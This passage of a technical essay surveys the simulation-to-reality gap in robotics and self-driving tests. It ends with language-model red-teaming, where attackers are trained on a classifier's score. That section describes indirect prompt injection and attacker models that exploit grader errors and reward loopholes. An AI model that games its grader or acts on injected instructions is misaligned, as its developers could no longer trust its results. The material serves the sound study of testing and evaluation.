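Jakobi's method depended on the designer's guess about which flaws in a simulator a controller might exploit, and later researchers looked for ways to rely less on that guess. Some ran a few tests on the real robot to find or correct the simulator's errors. Others randomised far more of the simulator than Jakobi had, once computers could run thousands of simulated robots at once. Swarm robotics researchers tried to predict failures on real robots by testing finished controllers in a different simulator.

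### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed the *transferability approach*, which leaves the simulator's flaws in place and steers the search away from them. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a test on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined its gait, and the fitness was the distance it covered in 10 seconds. They first evolved gaits the usual way, in simulation only. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the robot.

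Because the gait had only two settings, the researchers could map nearly everything the search might find. They ran 5,500 tests in the simulator and 5,500 on the real robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one had only one important peak. Many gaits around one simulated peak covered more than 900 mm both in the simulator and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. Gaits around another simulated peak did very well in the simulator and very badly on the robot. The simulator handled slipping feet poorly, and unstable gaits magnified small errors.

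So the simulator was accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others, and the fitness score did not distinguish between them. The transferability approach adds a second score, an estimate of how closely a gait's simulated behaviour will match its real behaviour:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in simulation, selecting for both fitness and estimated transferability.
2. Every 20 generations, run one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population. Measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path.
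3. Use these measurements to estimate the transferability of every other gait. The estimate is a weighted average that gives most weight to tested gaits with similar behaviour in simulation, judged by distance covered, average body height and final heading.
4. After 200 generations, take the fittest gait whose estimated transferability is above a chosen threshold.

This method needs only about ten tests on the robot. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and in reality, and they went further on the real robot than those of any other method tested. The other methods included evolution directly on the robot, with 20 real tests, and evolution in simulation followed by ten steps of fine-tuning on the robot. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis put the difference between simulated and real fitness at under 10% for high-performing gaits found this way, compared with more than 100%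 for the best gait from simulation alone.

Mouret and colleagues also used the ten tests to predict real fitness directly, but this did not significantly improve on evolving gaits on the robot itself. A model that predicts how far any gait will carry a robot has to capture a good deal of physics, which is hard to learn from ten examples. Predicting when the simulator will be wrong can be much easier. For example, simulated robots sometimes leap unrealistically into the air when they hit the ground, and a limit on body height is enough to exclude those gaits.

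The robot was an easy case, with two settings and many good gaits, although the team reports similar results on a second task based on Jakobi's T-maze. The search also missed both of the best gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm in the simulator and on the robot, and it can't find a gait that works on the robot but fails in the simulator. A red-teaming search could do the equivalent by having people label a few answers during the run and then avoiding the kinds of answer that the judge scores incorrectly, but it might also avoid some real weaknesses.

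### Repairing the simulator

Real tests can also help correct the simulator. The simplest method is *system identification*, in which engineers adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until its output matches recordings of the real robot. However, different settings can reproduce the same recordings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm pushing a block across a table. If the block resists more than expected, the block may be heavier than the simulator assumes, the table may be rougher, or both.

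Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson developed an algorithm that handles this ambiguity by evolving the simulator as well as the robot's behaviour. The robot performs an action and records what its sensors report. One search then evolves several simulators that reproduce the recordings so far. A second search looks for a new action for which those simulators predict different sensor readings, and the robot performs that action next, so that each real test eliminates as many wrong simulators as possible. After several rounds, the program evolves a gait in the best simulator and runs it on the robot. In 2006 Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson used this method on a four-legged robot that began without a model of how its parts were connected. The robot worked out a model, used it to walk, and revised it to find a new gait after the researchers removed part of a leg.

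Mouret and colleagues doubted that automatic repair would be enough. A program that adjusts a rigid-body simulator is unlikely to discover fluid dynamics, so the simulator would still lack some of the forces that act on a robot moving through water. One response is to train a neural network on the remaining errors and add its corrections to the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues describe several such *residual models*, including one that supplies missing aerodynamic forces for fast drones.

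Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe an experiment in which a robot coped with damage without any repair to the simulator. A program first evolved thousands of different gaits for an intact six-legged robot in simulation. When the researchers damaged the real robot, another algorithm tried out gaits from this collection on it and used each result to choose the next. For every kind of damage they tried, the algorithm needed no more than about a dozen tests to find a gait that worked well. The simulator was wrong about the damaged robot, but the gaits evolved in it were varied enough to include some that still worked.

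### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* means training a controller in many versions of a simulator, with properties such as mass, friction, lighting and delay drawn at random. Researchers hope that a controller that copes with all these versions will also cope with the real world. The technique resembles Jakobi's variation between trials, but it usually trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, and modern hardware can simulate thousands of robots in parallel. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, it contributed to a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube and to drones that beat human champions in races.

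In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) used two real machines to compare controllers trained with and without randomisation. One machine had to tilt a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other had to move a cart to keep a pole upright. Controllers trained without randomisation solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all ten with the pole. Those trained with randomisation succeeded in most cases.

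All the controllers had trained with sensor noise, but the ones that failed had not trained with physics that varied from one simulator to the next. This result supports Jakobi's view that noise during each trial is not enough. The evidence is limited because each figure comes from repeated runs of a single controller, and another training run might have turned out differently.

Researchers still have to decide what to vary and by how much. The Rubik's cube project used automatic domain randomisation, in which the program widens the ranges as the controller succeeds. Other methods estimate suitable ranges from recordings of the real robot. Researchers can also train a second program to disturb the robot as effectively as possible. Muratore and colleagues point out that such an adversary needs limits, because otherwise it can create situations in which no controller could succeed.

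None of these methods helps with an effect that the simulator leaves out. On the pole task, the gap between simulation and reality was larger for every controller, including those trained with randomisation. Muratore and colleagues suspected that the cart's worn plastic gear wheel, which their simulator did not model, was the cause.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Even if the real world resembles one of the random simulators, the score at the end of training tends to be too high. Muratore and colleagues call this *simulation optimisation bias* and express it with a short formula. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of controller θ in a simulator with settings ξ. Its true average, J(θ), is its mean score over all the settings that might occur. Training can use only n sampled simulators, so it maximises the sample average

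Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

For any controller chosen in advance, the sample average is right on average. But training reports the highest sample average among all the controllers it could choose. The bias is the difference between what this maximum is expected to be and the best true average that any controller can achieve:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0.

The bias can't be negative. In every sample, the winner's sample average is at least as high as that of the controller with the best true average. That controller's expected sample average equals its true average, so the winner's expected sample average is at least as high as the best true average.

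A similar argument shows that the bias never grows when n increases. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 overlapping sets of n. A controller's average score over all the simulators is the mean of its averages over these sets. A search on all the simulators has to choose the same controller for every set, while separate searches could choose the best one for each. So the winning score on n + 1 simulators can't exceed the mean of the separate winning scores, each of which is the result of an ordinary search on n simulators.

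Suppose a robot has to cross a floor that is equally likely to be rough or slippery. Controller A scores 100 on rough floors and 0 on slippery ones, controller B does the reverse, and controller C scores 65 on both. The true averages are 50, 50 and 65, so C is the best choice. With one simulated floor, the search picks A or B, with a perfect score of 100. With two floors, the winner scores 100 if both are the same kind, which happens half the time. If they differ, C wins with 65. The expected winning score is therefore 82.5.

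| Simulated floors | Expected winning score | Bias | Winner's expected true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 35 | 50 |
| 2 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 75 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 68 | 3 | 60 |
| 100 | about 65 | about 0 | about 65 |

The winner's reported score exceeds its true average by more than the bias, because the winner is often not the best controller. With ten floors the bias is 3 points, but the winner's true average is expected to be about 8 points below its reported score. The table also shows that a smaller bias does not guarantee a better winner. With three floors, at least two are of the same kind, and the controller that specialises in that kind scores at least 67, so C never wins.

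Muratore and colleagues use a related quantity to decide when to stop training. They train a candidate controller on one sample of simulators, then train several reference controllers on fresh samples. They compare the candidate with each reference controller on that reference controller's simulators. If the candidate does much worse, it has probably adapted to its own sample, and they start again with more simulators. They stop when a statistical upper limit on the candidate's shortfall is small enough.

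This requires many training runs, and the guarantee is only approximate. More importantly, it covers only simulators drawn from the same distribution, and nobody can be sure that the real world belongs to that distribution. In the example, 100 simulated floors remove nearly all the bias for rough and slippery floors, but they provide no information about carpet.

### Robot swarms and stronger optimisation

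A better optimiser finds higher scores, including ones that depend on a simulator's errors. Mauro Birattari's group in Brussels has studied this with swarms of simple robots that have to achieve something together. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested nine ways of evolving neural networks for a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots. Eight were versions of three advanced algorithms, CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT. The ninth, EvoStick, was a basic evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best 20 of 100 networks and fills the remaining places with mutated copies.

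The swarm had five missions, such as gathering on a black patch of floor or making round trips between a food source and a nest. Each method designed ten controllers per mission, with 200,000 simulation runs for each design. The researchers also included two comparisons:

- *Chocolate*, a method from Birattari's group, doesn't evolve networks. It assembles a controller from six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them.
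- *RandomWalk* makes each robot drive straight until it meets an obstacle, then turn for a random time and drive on. It involves no optimisation.

In simulation, all nine neural-network methods clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, their performance fell sharply, to well below Chocolate and only slightly above the random walk. The few differences among the nine in simulation also disappeared, so they would have been no basis for choosing a method to use on the real robots.

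The random walk performed about the same in both settings, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate for behaviour that nobody had optimised in it. The evolved controllers did worse on the real robots because they relied on details that the simulator got wrong. Simulated robots slid along walls and past one another, while real robots often got stuck and formed clusters. The simulated robots were also identical, while the real ones had slightly different sensors and motors, which disrupted the orderly circular movements that worked in simulation. All the methods had used simulator noise and random starting conditions, the standard precautions since the 1990s.

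Hasselmann and colleagues attribute Chocolate's better result to its limited choice of behaviours, which gives a search fewer ways to fit a simulator's quirks. This is plausible, but Chocolate differs from the other methods in other ways too, and the missions were all fairly simple. The study also doesn't show that advanced algorithms overfit more than basic ones, because the advanced ones did no better than EvoStick even in simulation.

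An earlier experiment by Birattari and colleagues gave evidence that more optimisation can do harm. They evolved controllers for different lengths of time and found that, beyond a certain point, further evolution improved the swarm in simulation but made it worse in reality. They called this *overdesign*, and *Complexity Measures*, a later paper on the design of swarms, attributes it to the reality gap. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they selected answers with a learned reward model. An obvious remedy is to stop the search early, but Hasselmann and colleagues write that a reliable way to do so still needs more research.

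### A second simulator as a check

Tests with 20 real robots are slow and expensive, so Birattari's group looked for a quicker, cheaper way to spot signs of overdesign. They evaluate finished controllers in a *pseudo-reality*, a simulator that differs from the one used in the design but does not have to be more accurate. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* describes a pseudo-reality that used the same software with different noise settings for the sensors and wheels. The researchers tested each controller ten times under the original settings and ten times under the new ones. A large drop in performance suggests that the controller depends on details of the original simulator and will probably do badly on real robots as well.

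*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) tested this idea on 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all with known results on real robots. It compared predictions from several pseudo-realities with the usual prediction, the controller's score in the simulator that produced it. Predictions of real performance from the pseudo-realities were more accurate.

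A pseudo-reality can reveal that a controller depends on a feature of the first simulator only if the second simulator differs in that feature. If robots slide along walls in both, a controller that relies on sliding will pass. A drop in score is therefore stronger evidence that a controller depends on features specific to the first simulator than a steady score is evidence that it doesn't. *Towards applied swarm robotics*, a review of obstacles to using swarms outside the laboratory, calls pseudo-reality a partial remedy that cannot guarantee reliability on real robots. A held-out judge has the same limitation if it shares the first judge's mistakes.

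### Recommendations of the 2026 review

Aljalbout and colleagues wrote their survey for the 2026 volume of the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*. They distinguish the reality gap, which is a difference between two environments, from the *performance gap*, which concerns a particular controller. If J_sim and J_real are a controller's expected scores in simulation and in reality, its performance gap is

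|J_sim − J_real|.

The performance gap can be small even when the simulator is crude, as Jakobi's T-maze controller showed. Aljalbout and colleagues consider this gap more important in practice and define the aim of transfer as minimizing it. Taken literally, that aim is too narrow, because a robot that never moves can have no performance gap, and the random walk in the swarm study had almost none. Mouret and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting for both fitness and transferability.

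The review's general procedure combines most of the methods above:

1. Build a simulator that includes everything relevant to the task.
2. Reduce its differences from reality as far as possible.
3. Choose training methods, such as domain randomisation, that help the controller cope with the differences that remain.
4. Train in simulation, preferably with many simulated robots in parallel.
5. Test the controller in the real environment where it will work.
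6. Adjust the simulator in the light of those tests, and train again.

A simulator can differ from the real robot in more than its physics. The robot may have a safety limit, a filter on its motor commands or a communication delay that the simulator lacks, and any of these can change what a controller does. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend running the same control software at the same rate in both places. Rewards need similar care, because a simulator can base them on information no real sensor provides, such as the exact moment of a collision.

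The review also lists ways to measure whether a simulator can be trusted. In *offline replay*, engineers record a real robot's commands and movements, give the same commands to the simulated robot, and measure how far its movements depart from the recording. This takes little effort, but it checks the simulator only for the kind of behaviour in the recording. An optimiser may later find a different behaviour for which the simulator is much less accurate.

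The *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* compares results instead of movements. Researchers test several controllers both in simulation and in reality and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A value near 1 means that controllers that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality. A value near 0, which is expected when differences seen in simulation vanish on the robots, means that simulated improvements are little guide to real ones. Even a perfect correlation does not show that the simulated scores are accurate. A simulator that overstated every success rate by 30 percentage points would still rank the controllers correctly and have a coefficient of 1.

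That distinction matters because researchers now also use simulators to evaluate controllers that were trained on real-world data. A robust controller can make up for a simulator's errors in training, but a simulator used for evaluation has to reproduce the controller's real performance, including its failures. Aljalbout and colleagues list how to achieve this as an open question.

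## Searching for driving failures in simulators

Developers of self-driving software rely heavily on simulators, because a simulated crash harms nobody and a computer can run far more scenarios than a test track can. In *search-based testing*, an optimiser varies the road, traffic or weather to find conditions in which the software fails. The roboticists in earlier sections searched for a controller that worked, whereas this search looks for failures in a finished controller, as red-teaming does. A flaw in the simulator can produce a crash that would not happen on the road, or hide one that would.

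### A search for the smallest distance

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested PeVi, a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians. In every scenario a car drives down a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five numbers define a scenario x: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and direction, and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point. One objective is the smallest distance between car and pedestrian at any time t,

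f(x) = minimum over t of distance(x, t),

and the search tries to make it as small as possible. It works like the evolution of robot controllers, but with scenarios in place of controllers. It starts with ten random scenarios, breeds new ones from those with low values of f, keeps the best ten of old and new, and continues for 150 minutes.

The full search also minimised the pedestrian's distance from PeVi's warning zone and the *time to collision*, which is the time until impact if the car and pedestrian kept their current speed and direction.

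A small distance shows that a situation is dangerous, but not that PeVi made a mistake, because PeVi only warns and never brakes. Borg and colleagues therefore counted a collision or near miss as a safety violation only if PeVi had also failed to detect the pedestrian. Of 400 scenarios from one simulator, 396 ended in a collision, but PeVi had detected the pedestrian in 171 of them. A grader that checked only for collisions would have counted those 171 as PeVi's failures.

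### The same scenarios in two simulators

Borg and colleagues ran 40 searches in each of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible. Each search returned ten scenarios, and they then ran every scenario in the other simulator.

| Where the 400 scenarios evolved | Violations in PreScan | Violations in Pro-SiVIC | Violations in both |
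|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 116 | 78 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 236 | 212 |

Only 34% of the violations found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, the car no longer came dangerously close to the pedestrian. In the other 45 it did, but PeVi now detected the pedestrian. Each simulator recorded more violations than the other on the scenarios that had evolved in it, as one would expect if the searches selected partly for simulator quirks. Both sets of results come from simulation, so these percentages measure how often the simulators agree, not what share of the violations would occur on a real road.

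The results from the two simulators also implied different repairs. In PreScan, the violations were associated mainly with car speeds above 68 km/h, and in Pro-SiVIC with the pedestrian's direction and speed. PeVi failed in both simulators in every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more, but no other pattern held in both.

Some objectives depended on the simulator more than others. When the Pro-SiVIC scenarios ran in PreScan, the distance to the warning zone changed by at most a metre in 87% of them. The time to collision, which came from the simulated sensors, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of scenarios. Borg and colleagues recommend objectives that rely as little as possible on components that differ between simulators.

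### Repeated runs that disagree

A test can pass on some runs and fail on others even in the same simulator with nothing changed. Software engineers call such a test *flaky*. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated tests several times each on five combinations of driving system and simulator. Between 1% and 74% of the tests were flaky, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. In one test, the car avoided a cyclist on the first run and hit them on the second. In another, it drove normally at first, but on the fifth run it veered off the road, crossed a parking lot and crashed into a building.

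Some of the variation comes from the video-game engines that some simulators run on, which perform many calculations in parallel and do not always finish them in the same order. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured repeated runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Positions deviated from their average by up to 59 cm, a large deviation when a near miss means a distance of under one metre. The deviation stayed within an acceptable 1 cm only if the computer was at most 75% busy and the simulation stopped at the first collision, so other programs running on the computer can affect whether a simulated car crashes.

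The problem persists with newer software. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* found that 43.6% of the 220 scenarios in a standard benchmark were flaky when run in CARLA. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but the driving system and scenarios were also different.

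Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish this accidental variation from variation that designers add on purpose, such as other drivers who behave unpredictably. Deliberate variation is much easier to control. Fixing the *random seed*, the number that starts a program's random choices, makes it repeatable, so a tester can replay the exact run that failed.

Flakiness matters more in a search, because the search keeps extreme results. Amini and colleagues compared a simple random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The second found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the setup. Some of these may be real weaknesses that appear only occasionally, but others may be flukes, as with Best-of-N.

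When a failure is re-run to check whether it was a fluke, the share of re-runs that fail is more informative than a rule that keeps the failure only if every re-run fails. If a test fails with probability r on each independent run, it will fail all of five re-runs with probability r⁵. For a freak crash with r = 0.05, that is about one in three million. But the rule would discard many real failures too. If a car fails half the time in some situation, the rule would keep that failure only 3% of the time, and if the car fails nine times in ten, 59% of the time. The rule would always keep a crash that a simulator flaw causes on every run.

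Re-running is also slow. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average, so five re-runs of one failure would take over an hour. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run, with F1 scores (which combine precision and sensitivity) between 82% and 96% on three setups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) simply discarded flaky tests, which made up 1% to 5% of the total, but doing the same in the CARLA benchmark would remove almost half of the scenarios, including any in which the car is truly close to its limits.

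### Requiring simulators to agree

Re-running a test in the same simulator can't reveal a simulator flaw that is always present, but a second simulator may not have that flaw. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) introduced *digital siblings*, two general-purpose simulators that stand in for a more faithful model of a particular car, its *digital twin*. A separate search runs in each sibling, then each sibling runs the tests found in the other, and failures that occur in both get priority. The combination predicted failures in the digital twin better than either sibling did alone.

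With this method, each search can still spend hours on failures that exist in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) makes the comparison during the search. Its program, MultiSim, runs every road layout in two simulators and looks for roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both, while also minimising the difference between the two results. This resembles the transferability approach in robotics, which selected gaits for both their fitness and their expected match with reality.

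The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems and checked the failures in a third simulator, counting a failure as valid only if it recurred on all five re-runs. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. The single-simulator searches faced a stricter test, because their failures had to recur in both of the other simulators, on ten re-runs instead of five.

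MultiSim's results depended heavily on which simulators it paired and which lane-keeping system it tested. When it paired BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures it found were valid for one system but only 25% for another. Searches in a single simulator generally found more failures in total, and for the first system, searching in the Udacity simulator alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair. Another pair found significantly fewer valid failures for that system than either of its simulators did alone. Requiring simulators to agree can therefore raise the proportion of failures that are valid while reducing the number of valid failures found.

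"Valid" here also means only that a failure occurred in all three simulators, since the study did not use a physical car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers use terms like "fidelity", "realism" and "validity" inconsistently, so validity rates from different studies may not be comparable.

Requiring two simulators to agree on a failure can discard most failures when one simulator is much cruder than the other. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) paired fast simulators, which give the car perfect information about its surroundings, with slower ones that model the physics in more detail. The two kinds gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all of the agreement was on scenarios that the car passed. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios,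 so requiring agreement would have discarded more than nine in ten of the scenarios in which at least one simulator reported a failure.

In one task, a slower car cuts in ahead. Searches in the fast simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failures that recurred in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator ran about half as many tests and found an average of 129 failures each.

SimFusion predicts when the fast simulator can be trusted. A classifier trained on scenarios that had run in both simulators estimates the probability that the two will agree on a new scenario. If the probability is above 80%, the scenario runs in the fast simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. The researchers checked all failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one. In the same amount of time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used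 only the detailed simulator.

Checking reported failures can't reveal failures that the fast simulator missed. Sorokin and colleagues therefore took a sample of the tests the car had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the detailed one. The car failed 20% of these tests in a braking task and 16% in a highway task.

### Checks on a physical car

Several simulators can share a flaw, so the strongest check is a real vehicle. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with its digital twin on the same 11-metre track. The study disturbed the camera images of three lane-keeping networks with corruptions and adversarial patterns. The corruptions, such as blur and fog, came in 19 types and five strengths. The adversarial patterns were small changes calculated to push the steering to one side. Each test was one lap, and the study scored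 the severity of a failure by whether the car recovered after leaving the track and how early it left.

| Disturbance | Pairs of tests | Equally severe | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 285 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 56% | 44% | 0% |

The simulator made ordinary disturbances look too harmless and optimised attacks look too dangerous. The adversarial patterns caused 32 failures in simulation, and 22 of them also occurred on the real car, a precision of 69%. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise and variety of real images weaken such attacks. They conclude that these attacks need testing only in simulation, because the real car never did worse. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid missing failures, but about three in ten of the simulated failures would not occur on the real car.

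The researchers trained separate copies of each network on simulated and real images, and calculated the attacks from the training images of the network under test. Some of the differences may therefore come from the networks or the patterns rather than the simulator. The results come from one model car on one indoor track.

Physical tests can also catch failures that the simulator missed, if they include tests that the simulated car passed. The real car failed 25 of 86 such tests. To choose which tests to repeat, Stocco and colleagues measured how much a network's steering predictions varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. Repeating only the 42 tests with the highest variation in simulation, about half of the total, would have found 21 of the 25 real failures.

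Testers can't safely reproduce a collision between a full-size car and a pedestrian, but they can use *mixed reality*, in which a real car drives with its real sensors and the obstacles are simulated. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared mixed reality and other simulated setups with real driving. In pure simulation, the system failed in some cases where the real one succeeded, and vice versa. Connecting a real vehicle to a simulated world removed errors in how the car responded to commands, but not errors in what its sensors picked up. Mixed reality matched the real results most consistently.

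### Spurious counterexamples in formal verification

Computer scientists who prove that systems are correct have a systematic way to handle false failures. In *model checking*, a program examines every sequence of steps that a mathematical model allows and looks for a *counterexample*, a sequence that breaks a rule. Realistic systems have too many states to examine, so the program works on an *abstract model* that merges many states into one. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) defines a *spurious counterexample* as one that exists in the abstract model but not in the full (concrete) model.

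A hypothetical traffic light cycles through green, amber, red, amber and back to green. It must always show red between two greens. An abstract model that treats both ambers as one state allows amber to lead to either red or green, so it contains the forbidden sequence green, amber, green, which the real light never shows. If the checker splits amber into "amber after green" and "amber after red", the false sequence disappears.

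*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates this correction. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) describes the loop, which it credits to Clarke and colleagues:

1. Check the abstract model. If it has no counterexample, the system obeys the rule and the process ends.
2. If there is a counterexample, check whether the concrete system can follow the same steps.
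3. If it can, report a real fault.
4. If it can't, add enough detail to the abstract model to rule out that counterexample, and return to the first step.

*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains that the first model can be very coarse because the loop adds detail only where a false counterexample shows it is needed.

The proof in the first step works because the abstract model allows everything the concrete system can do, and usually more, so it can produce false alarms but can't miss a violation. Driving simulators produce false alarms and also miss violations, so a search that finds no more crashes doesn't prove that the real car won't crash. A model checker can also determine exactly whether the concrete model allows a sequence, while a check on a real car is slow and may give a different result the next time.

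The last step is useful even without a proof, because each false failure contains information about what is wrong with the test. Bongard and Lipson's robots used real measurements in a similar way to eliminate incorrect simulators. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) takes a simpler approach, learning readable rules that describe which invalid or unrealistic inputs cause failures. The rules had an average accuracy of 83% on test cases that included computer networks and computer-controlled machines. A tester can then exclude those inputs from later searches. But this doesn't fix the simulator, and if a rule wrongly excludes valid inputs, the search will miss any real failures they cause.

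## Attackers trained on a grader's score, 2022 to 2026

A search in a driving simulator keeps the scenarios that score well and generates new ones from them. In 2022 researchers began to train language models as attackers in a similar way, with a classifier's score as the reward. In such training, a classifier error adds a false finding to the results and also changes what the attacker writes next.

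### The first trained attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues wanted to find more chatbot failures than people could by writing test questions by hand (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a large DeepMind language model. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model, trained to recognise offensive remarks, graded the replies.

The simplest of their four methods needed no training. Gopher continued a list of questions to ask someone until it had produced half a million, and the classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies. Two other methods reused the questions that had drawn flagged replies, either as examples to imitate or as training data. The fourth was reinforcement learning with the reward

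−log(1 − p),

where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 earns as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9.

An attacker trained this way tends to settle on one high-scoring question. To discourage this, Perez and colleagues added a *KL penalty*, which grows as the attacker's word choices move away from the starting model's. With the weakest penalty they tried, the classifier flagged more than 40% of the replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

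The flagged percentage can't show whether the chatbot had a real weakness when asked about being invisible or the classifier was wrong about its replies, because the same classifier supplied both the reward and the final count. If the classifier was wrong, most of the attacker's successes were false. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate. They advised that a classifier with many false positives should only be used to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

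### Goals and graders written by a model

In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI trained attackers on more specific tasks. A language model first wrote a large set of goals and a criterion for each one. It either invented the goals from a few examples or rewrote requests from an existing dataset. The attacker then learned to produce attacks for these goals. A second model answered a yes-or-no question about whether the target model's response met the criterion, and the attacker's reward was the probability that this grader gave to "yes".

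Separate criteria were essential for one of their two tasks, *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the target reads. A response in an odd style is a failure if the instruction to use that style came from a web page, but not if it came from the user, so a general filter that checks only the response can't distinguish the two cases.

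To get more varied attacks, Beutel and colleagues used *multi-step reinforcement learning*. The attacker made several attempts at the same goal, with its earlier attempts and their results in view, and earned more for attempts that differed from them. This diversity score had a loophole of its own, because an attacker could raise it by adding arbitrary text. The researchers therefore added a penalty for length. They multiplied the parts of the reward so that the attacker could not neglect one and make up for it with another:

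reward = success × similarity to an example attack × diversity × length score.

On the other task, getting the target to give unsafe answers, the success term averaged the scores of the goal-specific grader and a general content filter. An attack that fully triggered the filter but did not meet its goal could earn (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 for success. Most attacks followed this pattern. The filter counted 79% to 89% of them as successful, while the goal-specific graders counted only 3% to 15%. Multiplying the two scores would have removed this credit, but it might also have left the attacker with too little reward to learn from early in training.

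No general filter was available for prompt injection, where the trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained one. But goal-specific graders again determined both the training reward and the measured success rate, so the attackers could have exploited the graders, as Beutel and colleagues had warned. They had seen signs that narrower criteria reduced such exploitation, but described the evidence as anecdotal and the problem as open.

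### How one false win changes the attacker

In November 2026 researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia published a study of this problem. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against guardrails for financial services. Guardrails are filters that check what goes into and comes out of a language model. Each of the 50 training rounds had four steps:

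1. A goal generator proposes four goals, and the attacker writes 12 attacks for each.
2. The target responds to each attack, and a grader gives the result a compliance score c between 0 and 1. A low score means that the attack worked, and a score below 0.25 counts as a break.
3. The attacker's reward for each attack is r = 1 − c.
4. The training program compares each reward with those of the other attacks on the same goal, and makes the better attacks more likely and the worse ones less likely.

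The comparison in the last step produces a number called the *advantage*,

A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1),

where μ is the mean reward of the 12 attacks and σ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the words in that attack, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the target refuses all 12 attacks on a goal. The judge correctly gives 11 of the refusals c = 1, but misreads the twelfth and gives it c = 0. The rewards are then eleven zeros and a one, with a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.276. The misjudged attack gets an advantage of 0.917 / (0.276 + 0.1), or about 2.4, and the others get about −0.2 each. Training therefore strongly reinforces an attack that failed.

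The effect on later attacks depends on how reliably the judge repeats its mistake. Imagine a simplified attacker that chooses only between one misleading phrasing and everything else. It uses the phrasing one time in 12, the judge misreads the answer every time, and no other attack works. A simple version of the update multiplies the odds of the phrasing by

e^(s × sum of the false wins' advantages / 12),

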